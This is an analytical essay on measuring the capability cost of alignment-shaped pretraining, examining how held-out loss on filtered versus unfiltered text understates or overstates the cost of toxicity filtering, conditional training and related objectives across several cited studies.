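# Measuring the capability cost of alignment-shaped pretraining in language models

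## What alignment-shaped pretraining changes and what counts as a cost

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters to better predict billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web. They usually shape its behavior later, by training it on sample conversations or on human ratings of its answers. Alignment-shaped pretraining does part of that work in the first stage, by changing the data or the objective so that the model produces less unwanted text, such as insults, home addresses and sloppy code.

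Some evidence suggests that starting feedback early in pretraining helps. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models to avoid leaking personal information, then measured how much they still leaked. A model that had feedback throughout pretraining leaked 0.0013 items of personal information per character of output. A model that had ordinary pretraining for the first half of its tokens and feedback for the second half leaked 0.0018.

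A model learns grammar, facts and ordinary usage from unwanted text, such as a rude forum thread, as well as from an encyclopedia. Training that removes or penalises unwanted text may therefore weaken abilities the model's designers wanted to keep. This loss is the capability cost, which some papers call an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Nobody can measure general capability directly, so researchers use proxies, and the apparent size of the cost depends a good deal on which proxy they choose.

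### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it spreads a total probability of one over its whole vocabulary, and training pushes up the share that falls on the token that actually came next. To score a trained model, researchers take text it did not see in training and average the negative logarithm of those shares. The result is the held-out loss:

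$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_\theta(x_n \mid x_{<n})$$

Here $T$ is the test text, $N$ its length in tokens, $x_{<n}$ everything before token $n$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats and perplexity is its exponential, $e^{L(T)}$.

For example, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. Its loss on held-out C4 text was 2.37 nats, a perplexity of about 10.7. The model gave the right token a probability of about 9% on average (geometric mean), as if it were choosing at random among ten or eleven tokens. A 417-million-parameter model trained on the same pages had a loss of 2.62 nats, a perplexity of about 13.7. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities, so a loss 0.25 nats higher multiplies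 perplexity by about 1.28, whatever the starting loss.

Both numbers depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so a model's loss means little unless it is compared with another model's loss on the same test. Researchers care about loss because it tracks scale so closely. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) recounts the finding that loss on unseen text follows a power law in model size and training data size. The thesis also points out that loss is a flawed goal because minimizing it rewards imitation of whatever people wrote, including falsehoods, threats and buggy programs. A model that predicts text well will tend to continue buggy code with more bugs.

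### Six training objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, which together cover most of what a developer can do with text that a classifier has marked as unwanted. They cut each document $x$ into segments $x^1, \ldots, x^{|x|}$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A scoring program gave each segment a reward $R(x^i)$, higher for more acceptable text. The researchers then trained the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise one of the following quantities, summed over all documents.

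Ordinary pretraining is maximum likelihood estimation, and ignores the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

The baseline model learns from every segment equally. Its training objective is the loss defined above, up to sign and averaging, so held-out loss measures exactly what the baseline was trained to optimize. This gives the baseline some advantage in any comparison by loss.

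Document filtering applies the same formula, but only to documents that score well enough overall. Let $\bar R(x)$ be the average reward of a document's segments, $t$ the threshold it has to clear, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ a factor that equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\bar R(x) > t\bigr]\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

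The model trains only on documents that pass the test. Because the test applies to a document's average score, a long, mild document with one vile sentence can pass. Removing a document that fails also removes its harmless sentences.

Conditional training throws nothing away. It places a control token $c^i$ before each segment, "good" if the reward reaches the threshold and "bad" if it does not, and then trains by maximum likelihood on the tagged text:

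$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \ldots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

The model still learns to predict the worst sentences in the collection, but as text that follows a "bad" tag. The operator then sets the tag to "good" when using the model. In replies under their LessWrong summary, *pretraining language models with human preferences*, the authors explain that only about the safest 5% of sentences were tagged "good", so much harmless prose was tagged "bad". If such a model writes competently in "good" mode, most of that competence must have carried over from text tagged "bad".

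Unlikelihood training treats acceptable segments in the ordinary way and trains against the others, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\; \sum_{j} \log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\bigr)$$

The index $j$ runs over the tokens of a segment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns from all the text but learns to avoid the unwanted part. The penalty is larger for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty term is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3; at a probability of 0.001 it is about −0.001. So in an insulting sentence the penalty is largest for the most predictable tokens, often function words and word endings, and close to zero for a rare slur. The method was originally used for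 a narrower purpose, to stop a model from repeating itself. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a version in which the penalised tokens can be those that have already occurred in the passage, except the true next token.

Reward-weighted regression keeps every segment and changes how much each one counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\, \exp\bigl(R(x^i)/\beta\bigr)$$

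The weights differ sharply when $\beta$ is small and become nearly equal as it grows. In the toxicity experiment, the reward was minus the estimated probability that a sentence is toxic, so it lay between −1 and 0, and the researchers settled on $\beta = 1$. The weights therefore ranged from 1 for a non-toxic sentence down to about 0.37 for the most toxic one. Because the model was still trained to imitate even the most toxic sentences, this objective unsurprisingly reduced toxic output only slightly.

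Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward in the exponent by the advantage, the amount by which a segment's reward exceeds what the model expected at that point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\, \exp\bigl(A(x^i_j)/\beta\bigr) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\bigl[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\bigr]^2$$

Here $V_\theta(x^i_j)$ is the model's running estimate of the reward, and $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) uses the same exponential weight on an agent's recorded actions. The model again learns from all the text, but a mildly rude sentence may get more weight in a vicious argument than in a cookbook. The second sum trains the reward estimate. Since the estimator shares all but its last layer with the language model, some of the network's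 capacity goes to predicting rewards. In the experiment on Python code, the chosen coefficient on the language-modelling term was $\alpha = 0.05$.

### The shared design of the 2023 experiments

Much of the evidence on how the proxies behave comes from this one study. All of its models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and each training run used 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that model size under published scaling laws.

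Korbak and colleagues used three tasks. For toxicity, the training data were 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the reward came from Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments. The personal-information task used data drawn from the Pile in the same way, with rewards from Scrubadub, which detects names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The third task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub and counted violations of PEP8, Python's official style guide. The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each finished model and scored them with the program that had supplied the rewards. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the baseline and 0.0011 for conditional training.

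Filtering is harder to evaluate than the other objectives because it leaves less text to train on. To keep the token budget fixed, the researchers trained on the remaining documents several times. They report on LessWrong that they kept the best-scoring quarter, which implies about four passes. A filtered model can then fall behind because the removed documents may have contained something useful, or because a fourth pass over a document may teach less than the first. A baseline trained for four passes on a random quarter of the collection would separate these effects. Without one, the measured drop in capability reflects filtering and repetition together, and it might be smaller for a developer with enough fresh text to repeat less.

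### Forms since 2025

Later work is much larger and often combines several of these methods. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filters harmful web pages, rewrites others to give the harmful material context, adds examples of refusals, and tags what remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, whereas older work dropped whole documents. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested both adding and removing data with 6.9-billion-parameter models. In some runs, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure.

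Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections, written in line with a statement of values, into about a tenth of the training documents. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, changed pretraining more radically by replacing plain next-token prediction with a method that splits text into 128-token chunks. A stronger model rewrites the next chunk if it is unsafe or low quality, then judges the original, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained, which learns to prefer the version judged best. Held-out loss is a questionable measure for such a model because its training often rewards text that differs from the original continuation.

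Tagging is also used for purposes other than safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) added quality labels to the training text of models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. The models matched the baseline's scores in mathematics and code with up to 2.8 times less compute, so a capability cost can evidently be negative. As an example of ordinary commercial practice, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists removing sexual content and personal data among the steps in preparing its pretraining corpus.

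### Capability cost as a comparison

Korbak defines a capability as the ability to perform some task of human interest, measured by a score on a benchmark. A capability cost is then a difference between two such scores, and it needs a second model: the baseline, pretrained in the ordinary way on unaltered data. For loss, the difference is the loss gap,

$$\Delta(T) = L_{\text{altered}}(T) - L_{\text{baseline}}(T),$$

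and it is positive when the altered model predicts the text $T$ less well.

For a fair comparison, the two models must differ only in the intervention. Matching their sizes is easy, but matching their training tokens is harder because filtering changes how many there are. Korbak and colleagues repeated the kept documents. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text by resampling from the kept text, which left 453.5 billion distinct tokens in a budget of 500 billion, far less repetition than four passes over the data. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in their batches but switched off the loss on them, so the filtered model and the baseline went through the same data in the same order. The filtered model did not repeat any data, but it learned from 5.5% fewer tokens. These three versions of filtering use different baselines, so their capability costs are not directly comparable.

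Differences in tuning effort are easier to overlook. In the 2023 study, the researchers searched for a good learning rate and batch size separately for each objective and task, which is more care than many such comparisons get. But for objectives with extra settings ($t$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$), they repeated the search for each setting and picked the winner partly by its KL divergence from GPT-3, which was also their main measure of capability. The baseline had no such settings to choose from. In the toxicity experiment, the search also selected a batch size of 1,024 for reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, against 64 for the baseline, so on a fixed number of tokens these two objectives got one sixteenth as many parameter updates. Some of their poor performance may therefore come from the optimiser, but I don't know how much.

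Cui and colleagues include the compute used to label the data in the altered model's total. They use the common approximation of $6N$ operations per training token for a model of $N$ parameters, and $2N$ per token for a labelling model. By that rule, the Detoxify classifier, which has a 124-million-parameter base network, would add about a third to the compute needed to train a language model of the same size. For a 7-billion-parameter model it would add well under 1%, and the labels can be reused across many runs. Labelling compute therefore matters mainly in small experiments. Cui and colleagues also select the baseline's prompt prefix from the same set as the tagged model's, so that a gain from the prompt is not mistaken for a gain from training.

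Random variation is the hardest factor to match between models. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds will not score identically, and that difference can hide a small capability loss or create the appearance of one. Tice and colleagues did not have the compute to repeat their runs with new seeds, since each took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

### Intended change and collateral loss

Even a perfectly matched comparison mixes the intended change with collateral loss. A model that no longer imitates insults will give real insults a lower probability, so its loss on insulting text will rise. That change is intended and should not count as damage. Collateral loss is any other decline in the model's abilities, such as worse prediction of innocent text, weaker reading, or poorer code.

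Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 for toxicity, and their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The filtered model's loss was 0.90 nats above the baseline's on held-out documents that a toxicity classifier rated most toxic, and 0.17 nats above it on those rated least toxic. Most of the larger increase is the filter's intended effect, but the smaller one is a cost, because the filter was not meant to make the model worse at clean prose.

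The classifier's score does not always separate the two. Toxicity classifiers tend to react to words that name minority groups, whatever the sentence says about them, so a filter removes some text that its designers would have kept had they read it. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, the baseline model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414 nats), but filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors.

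Whether a lost capability counts as a cost also depends on what the designers want from the model. Someone who wants it never to write abuse may still want it to recognise abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on their models' internal representations, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 when the underlying model had trained on strictly filtered text. That is a loss for a content moderator. Filtering for dangerous knowledge, by contrast, is meant to remove a capability, so in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, poor performance in the filtered field is the intended result. A capability cost is therefore always relative to what the designers wanted to keep. If a study omits this, readers have to guess which part of the performance gap is a cost.

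This may be why summaries of the same result can sound so different. Korbak and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues for the claim that filtering out all undesirable content "severely handicaps" a model's capabilities. But Welbl and colleagues describe the effect of filtering on loss as "moderate" and say it grows with the strength of the filter.

### The families of proxy

Held-out loss is the proxy that takes the least compute to measure. Researchers compute it on either filtered test text, which contains only what the training filter would let through, or unfiltered test text. KL divergence from a reference model measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from those of a stronger model, and by this measure conditional training offered the best trade-off in the 2023 study. Fine-tuning scores come from training the pretrained model further on labelled tasks and then testing it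 on those tasks. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, conditional training again came closest to the baseline. Benchmark scores without fine-tuning come from giving the model questions or problems directly. Tice and colleagues found that their models with added documents averaged 2 to 4 percentage points below the baseline across seven such tests. Equivalent size or compute converts a loss gap into the size or training compute at which an ordinary model would have the same loss.

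## Why perplexity on filtered text understates the cost

When researchers measure held-out loss on filtered text, they leave out the text on which the altered model has usually changed most, and much of that text can be harmless writing that the filter removed by mistake. Researchers can easily use filtered test text by default, because a slice held out from a filtered collection has passed the same filter. Some may also choose it on purpose, because they think a model trained to avoid insults should not be penalized for predicting them badly.

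### The loss gap as a weighted average

Suppose the training filter would take out a share $r$ of the tokens in a test collection $T$. Call the kept text $K$ and the removed text $R$. Held-out loss is an average over tokens, so for any model

$$L(T) = (1-r)\,L(K) + r\,L(R)$$

Subtracting the baseline's loss from the altered model's gives the same formula for the loss gap:

$$\Delta(T) = (1-r)\,\Delta(K) + r\,\Delta(R)$$

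Testing on kept text alone therefore misses the amount

$$\Delta(T) - \Delta(K) = r\,\bigl[\Delta(R) - \Delta(K)\bigr]$$

Perplexity on filtered text understates the altered model's decline whenever the model has worsened more on removed text than on kept text. The understatement is the share of test text removed multiplied by the difference between the two declines, so it is small if the filter removes little of the test text or if the declines are nearly equal.

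Because $r$ counts tokens, a long document affects it more than a short one. For filters that delete single sentences or words, the formula holds only if researchers score each whole document before separating the kept tokens from the removed ones. If they delete first, the remaining tokens lose some of their context and become harder for both models to predict.

For example, Welbl and colleagues found that their strictest filter produced a gap of 0.17 nats on the least toxic text and 0.90 on the most toxic. If 0.6% of the test tokens are of the most toxic kind and the rest are of the least toxic kind, the overall gap is 0.994 × 0.17 + 0.006 × 0.90 = 0.174 nats, almost the same as on kept text alone. If the toxic share is 20%, the gap is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.316 nats. The altered model's perplexity is then 37% higher than the baseline's, while a test on kept text would show an increase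 of only 19%.

The lower share is realistic for C4, where 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective API, Jigsaw's online toxicity classifier. But C4's makers had already removed pages containing words from a list of slurs and vulgar terms. In the web text used to train GPT-2, the share was 4.3%, which would make the gap 0.201 nats. So "unfiltered" only means that nobody has applied the filter under test, and perplexity on a collection like C4 may still understate the cost.

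### Loss by toxicity score in C4

In the example above, the filter removes only the most toxic documents, but the filters in the 2021 experiments removed far more. Welbl and colleagues trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each for 300,000 steps with the same batch size. The baseline trained on all of C4. For the other three, they dropped every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They then measured loss on held-out C4 text, on the same text sorted by toxicity score, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss gap is in brackets.

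| Training data | All C4 | Score below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 and above | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 (baseline) | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 (85% left) | 2.42 (+0.05) | 2.33 (+0.03) | 2.49 (+0.06) | 3.16 (+0.54) | 2.93 (+0.06) |
| Threshold 0.1 (57% left) | 2.48 (+0.11) | 2.32 (+0.02) | 2.59 (+0.16) | 3.28 (+0.66) | 2.97 (+0.10) |
| Threshold 0.05 (22% left) | 2.66 (+0.29) | 2.47 (+0.17) | 2.80 (+0.37) | 3.52 (+0.90) | 3.14 (+0.27) |

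The row for threshold 0.1 gives the cleanest test of the decomposition, because its lowest toxicity group is exactly the text that the filter keeps. The filtered model's loss is 0.02 nats higher than the baseline's on that text and 0.11 nats higher on C4 as a whole. A researcher who tested only on filtered text would have missed about four fifths of the loss gap.

The lowest group does not closely match the text that the strictest filter keeps. About 35% of all documents score between 0.05 and 0.1, so this filter removes more than half of the group. The gap of 0.17 nats is therefore probably too high for the text it keeps, which would make the understatement larger than the table shows.

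The gap on kept text is small partly because the training budget is fixed. Every removed document makes room for another that passes the filter, so the model filtered at threshold 0.1 trained on about 1.75 times as much low-toxicity text as the baseline did. All else equal, it should have predicted such text better, but it did slightly worse. The two possible reasons are again lost content and repeated documents, though the researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller sets, which is some evidence against repetition.

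Gaps of 0.02 and 0.03 nats are close to the smallest this experiment can resolve. The losses are rounded to 0.01, and the paper gives the baseline's loss on C4 as 2.40 in its description of the model but 2.37 in its results. The middle filter did marginally better than the weakest one on low-toxicity text, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference between 0.02 and 0.11 is more reliable, because the gap rises steadily from the least toxic group to the most toxic for all three filters.

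The most toxic documents are too rare to account for the missing cost. The lowest-toxicity group holds 57% of documents, the middle group about 42% and the top group 0.6%. With these shares as a rough stand-in for token shares, the groups contribute about 0.097, 0.157 and 0.005 nats to the overall gap for the strictest filter. The total is 0.26, a little under the measured 0.29, and rounding and differences in document length could explain the rest. The middle group contributes about 60% of the gap and the most toxic group about 2%.

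This matters because the middle group is largely harmless. A Perspective score estimates the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, so a document scoring 0.2 is four times as likely to be acceptable as toxic. The classifier was trained on forum comments and may be less accurate on web pages, but human readers have found the same pattern with another filter.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. They wrote short hateful statements and appended each one to the opening of every document. If the model gave the statement a high probability, they took the document to express similar views and marked it for removal. Eleven colleagues then read a sample and judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful,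 compared with 0.7% of those marked to be kept, so the filter did select for harmful text. But they judged 83% of the documents marked for removal to be harmless, and another 5.9% discussed hateful views or argued against them.

If designers want a model to handle the harmless part of the removed text, the relevant gap lies between the gap on kept text and the gap on all text. For the filter with threshold 0.1, those gaps are 0.02 nats on kept text and 0.11 on all of C4. If three quarters of the middle toxicity group is harmless, and the gap on that part equals the group's average, the average gap over all the text the designers want handled is about 0.07 nats. This estimate is probably too high, because the filtered model is likely to have lost more on the group's toxic documents than on its harmless ones.

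WikiText-103 is a useful check because it comes from a different source and contains little abuse. With the strictest filter, the gap on WikiText-103 was 0.27 nats, nearly as large as on all of C4 and well above the 0.17 on low-toxicity web pages. Wikipedia covers wars, crimes, diseases and sexuality in neutral language, and a strict toxicity filter may remove many web pages on those subjects. That would explain the result, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

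The choice of test text can reverse the ranking of two models. On low-toxicity pages, the strictly filtered model had a lower loss than a small ordinary model with 417 million parameters (2.47 against 2.55). On all of C4, the ordinary model had the lower loss (2.62 against 2.66), and on the most toxic pages its loss was lower by 0.61 nats.

### Scoring each model on its own kind of text

A worse mistake is to test each model on a held-out slice of its own training data. On low-toxicity text, the model trained with the weakest filter has a loss of 2.33 and the baseline has a loss of 2.30, so the filtered model is 0.03 nats worse. But the baseline's loss on all of C4 is 2.37, so testing each model on its own data would make the filtered model look 0.04 nats better.

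The mismatched comparison mixes the loss gap with a difference in how hard the two texts are:

$$L_{\text{altered}}(K) - L_{\text{baseline}}(T) = \Delta(K) - r\,\bigl[L_{\text{baseline}}(R) - L_{\text{baseline}}(K)\bigr]$$

The last term measures how much easier the test became when the filter removed part of it. In this example it is 0.07 nats, more than twice the real gap, and is unrelated to either model's training. It can arise unintentionally when a training program reports validation loss for two runs that each drew their validation text from their own data.

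The error can also make the filtered model look worse than it is. This happens when the removed text is easier to predict than the rest, as repetitive boilerplate spam would be. As with any comparison of losses, scoring both models on the same text fixes the problem.

### Dialects and identity groups

The decomposition works for any division of the test text, and a large increase in loss on a rare kind of writing can leave the average almost unchanged. African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. If filtering raised a model's loss on that dialect by 1 nat, its loss on C4 would rise by 0.0007 nats, too little to notice in results rounded to two decimals.

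Welbl and colleagues looked for such effects by measuring the loss gap separately on tweets in African-American English and tweets in what the dataset calls White Aligned English. The baseline already had a higher loss on the African-American English tweets (5.53 nats against 4.77), and filtering widened the difference. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had earlier found a similar disparity and traced it to accidental associations in toxicity datasets, which detoxification methods pick up.

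Filtered test text hides this loss particularly well. The classifier was more likely to rate tweets in African-American English as toxic, so filtering with it would remove more of the dialect from the test, as it does from the training data. Even unfiltered C4 contains too little of the dialect to reveal the loss, so researchers need a test set built to measure it.

The results for ethnic groups show why the gap between the filtered and baseline models' losses is more informative than the filtered models' losses alone. On Wikipedia sentences about people, the baseline predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (3.46 nats against 3.68). Filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, but someone who looked only at the filtered models' losses might have missed the damage because that text was easier to predict to begin with. A small gap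 is weaker evidence than a large one, because a model can avoid a whole subject with little effect on its loss, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters applied to a model's output.

### Experiments in which the test filter made little difference

Not every experiment found a larger gap on unfiltered text. Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters and found that those trained on unfiltered data did best on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences. They suspected that the benchmark partly explained this result, and found that 2.3% of its test sentences contained words from their blocklist of slurs and explicit terms.

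In a follow-up, they trained two models with 128 million parameters, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered with the blocklist. They tested both on the original benchmark and on a version without the sentences that contained blocklisted words. The last column shows the loss gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

| Test sentences | Trained on unfiltered data | Trained on filtered data | Loss gap (nats) |
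|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.12 | 80.44 | 0.095 |
| Without listed words | 85.69 | 94.31 | 0.096 |

The gap is the same in both rows. Removing the sentences with listed words did not reduce it, so the filtered model must have been worse at ordinary news sentences. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, showed the same pattern. These results are evidence against the researchers' suggestion that models optimized for safety may lose performance because standard benchmarks contain toxic text.

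Removing only 2.3% of sentences was unlikely to make a large difference between the rows. But if the gap on those sentences had been 0.90 nats, as on the most toxic pages in C4, the gap on the full benchmark would have been about 0.114 nats instead of 0.095. The gap on those sentences may have been smaller because a news sentence with a vulgar word is otherwise a normal news sentence. If the filtered model's loss is 3 nats higher on one word in 25, its average loss on the sentence rises by only 0.12 nats. A filter that removes whole forums and styles of writing should have a larger effect.

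In the table, removing a few sentences raised both models' perplexity by about 17%, or 0.16 nats. Even if both models had predicted those sentences perfectly, with zero loss, the removal alone could explain this rise only if they contained at least 3.6% of the tokens. If they contained 2.3%, their average loss would have to be about −2.4 nats, which is impossible because loss cannot be negative. Something else probably changed between the two tests, such as how the text was prepared or how perplexity was normalised. The change affected both models almost equally, so the equal gaps may well be real, but they are weaker evidence than they appear from the precise numbers.

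The same table also shows that a mismatched comparison can overstate the cost. The filtered model on filtered sentences (perplexity 94.31) looks 0.25 nats worse than the unfiltered model on all sentences (73.12), but the actual gap is less than 0.10.

So perplexity on filtered text tends to understate the capability loss, but these experiments show that the tendency has limits. It depends on the filter and the test text, and a blocklist applied to news sentences may produce no understatement at all.

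*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly, though on models that had already finished pretraining. In its main method, an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model generates many passages, a classifier selects the least toxic half, and the model trains further on those. Perplexity on validation text rose afterwards. The researchers thought toxic documents in the validation set might explain part of the rise, so they measured perplexity again on the least toxic 50%, 10% and 5% of the set.

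| Validation text | Original model | After further training | Rise in perplexity | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.18 | 11.19 | 1.01 | 0.095 |
| Least toxic 50% | 9.65 | 10.60 | 0.95 | 0.094 |
| Least toxic 10% | 9.31 | 10.22 | 0.91 | 0.093 |
| Least toxic 5% | 9.07 | 9.95 | 0.88 | 0.093 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that toxic documents account for some of the damage because perplexity rises less on filtered text. But the original model's perplexity is also lower on that text, and a fixed loss gap always produces a smaller rise in perplexity when the starting perplexity is lower. The loss gap itself falls only from 0.095 to 0.093 nats, so toxic documents account for about 2% of it. Their decision to report perplexity on the full validation set, because the trend is almost the same, is better supported than their explanation.

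The gap is probably flat because the passages were sampled in a way that excludes the least probable words at each step. A model trained on such samples learns to expect unusual words less often, which makes it worse at predicting human writing, whether polite or rude.

Training the model instead on real web documents, selected as the least toxic 2% of a collection, produced a much smaller gap that did depend on the test text. The gap was 0.021 nats on all validation text and 0.016 on the least toxic tenth. Excluding the more toxic text therefore removed about a quarter of the gap, which fits the decomposition.

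Neither result applies directly to alignment-shaped pretraining. The models behind both results had learned from toxic text throughout pretraining, and a short period of further training need not erase much of that. A model that never trained on such text should predict it less well, so its gap should vary more with toxicity, as it did for Welbl and colleagues.

### Choosing the weights

Anyone who combines many sources into one test collection has to decide how much each source counts. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token open training collection and the experiments behind its filters. The paper reports perplexity on Paloma, a test collection that covers hundreds of kinds of text, and gives separate results for many of its sources, including the forums 4chan and Gab, tweets in African-American English and Wikipedia articles.

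Paloma computes its combined score by sampling the marked domains within a source equally, whatever their real size. In effect, the benchmark's design sets $r$ in the decomposition. If hostile forums made up a tenth of an equally weighted test, the earlier gaps of 0.17 and 0.90 nats would give an overall gap of 0.243 nats, however rare such forums are on the web. Equal weights make losses on rare kinds of text easier to see, but the combined score no longer estimates performance on typical web text. Reporting separate figures for each source avoids this problem because readers can choose weights that suit their purpose.

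The toxicity filter results in this study also suggest that removing text does not always reduce a model's capability. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise hateful and sexual sentences, then compared a lenient threshold, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text, with a strict one, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens, and the models trained on strictly filtered text generally scored better on downstream tasks. They still chose the lenient filter for Dolma because the strict one would have left too little text.

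Ngo and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. Their likelihood filter removed documents that the blocklist had left in, yet the resulting models did better on the news benchmark than models trained with the blocklist alone. In both cases the extra text that the filter removed was apparently less useful than what replaced it. Soldaini and colleagues found little overlap between the text their toxicity filters removed and the text their quality filters removed, which suggests that the toxicity filter was not simply catching low-quality pages.

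The decomposition still holds given these results, since it also applies to negative gaps. A filter can improve a model on kept text while weakening it on removed text, and a test on kept text would then show only the improvement.

### Separate losses for removed and neighbouring text

The 2021 and 2022 studies dealt with toxicity, and mostly with models that are small by current standards. Filtering for dangerous knowledge, which is meant to raise the loss on removed text, has the same measurement problem in a different form. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge and reported loss on three kinds of text for models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The three were medical articles from PubMed, for the removed subject; biology preprints from bioRxiv, for knowledge close to medicine but worth keeping; and papers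 in other fields, including philosophy, for everything else.

Scoring neighbouring and distant text separately is better than giving all kept text a single score. A medical filter, for example, is most likely to remove biology by mistake and least likely to remove philosophy. Averaging the two can hide a serious loss in biology, because the filter barely affects the philosophy papers.

The boundaries between the test sets also matter, since a biology paper may contain a paragraph on treatment. Rathi and Radford therefore used a language model to remove misplaced documents from each set, then removed individual tokens that belonged to another subject. Without these removals, some of the intended loss in medicine would have shown up as collateral loss in biology.

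They then varied the strictness of the filter for 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, and plotted loss on biology against loss on medicine. At the same medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering. A single perplexity could not have shown this difference. On medical text alone, two filters can look equally effective even if one does more damage to biology, and on mixed text, a higher loss could mean that the filter removed more medical knowledge or that it did more damage to biology.

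Even separate losses can favour one method. In a version of token filtering called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that loss is then a somewhat privileged measure, because the intervention acts directly on it. A model could predict medical text badly and still have learned medical facts from the context, so the researchers also tested their largest models on medical questions.

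## What loss on unfiltered text overcounts and misses

Testing on unfiltered text includes the writing that filtered test text leaves out, but the same part of the loss calculation causes two errors. The test counts the intended drop in unwanted text as a loss of capability, and its result barely changes when a whole topic nearly disappears from a model's output.

### The loss of an ideal altered model

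Imagine a model that has learned everything there is to learn from a body of text, insults included, but produces only text that its designers want. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a text $x$, $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ the probability that a reader would accept it, and $P(\text{good})$ the share of all text that readers accept. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model gives $x$ the probability $p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)/P(\text{good})$, so its loss on the whole text is

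$$-\ln p(x\mid \text{good}) = -\ln p(x) - \ln P(\text{good}\mid x) + \ln P(\text{good})$$

The first term on the right is the loss of a perfect ordinary model. The other two make up the loss gap.

Suppose readers accept 90% of sentences but would accept one particular 20-token sentence with a probability of only 0.01. The last two terms are then 4.605 and −0.105, which add up to 4.5 nats for the sentence, or 0.225 nats per token. The altered model's perplexity on the sentence is therefore 25% higher than the baseline's, despite no loss of knowledge.

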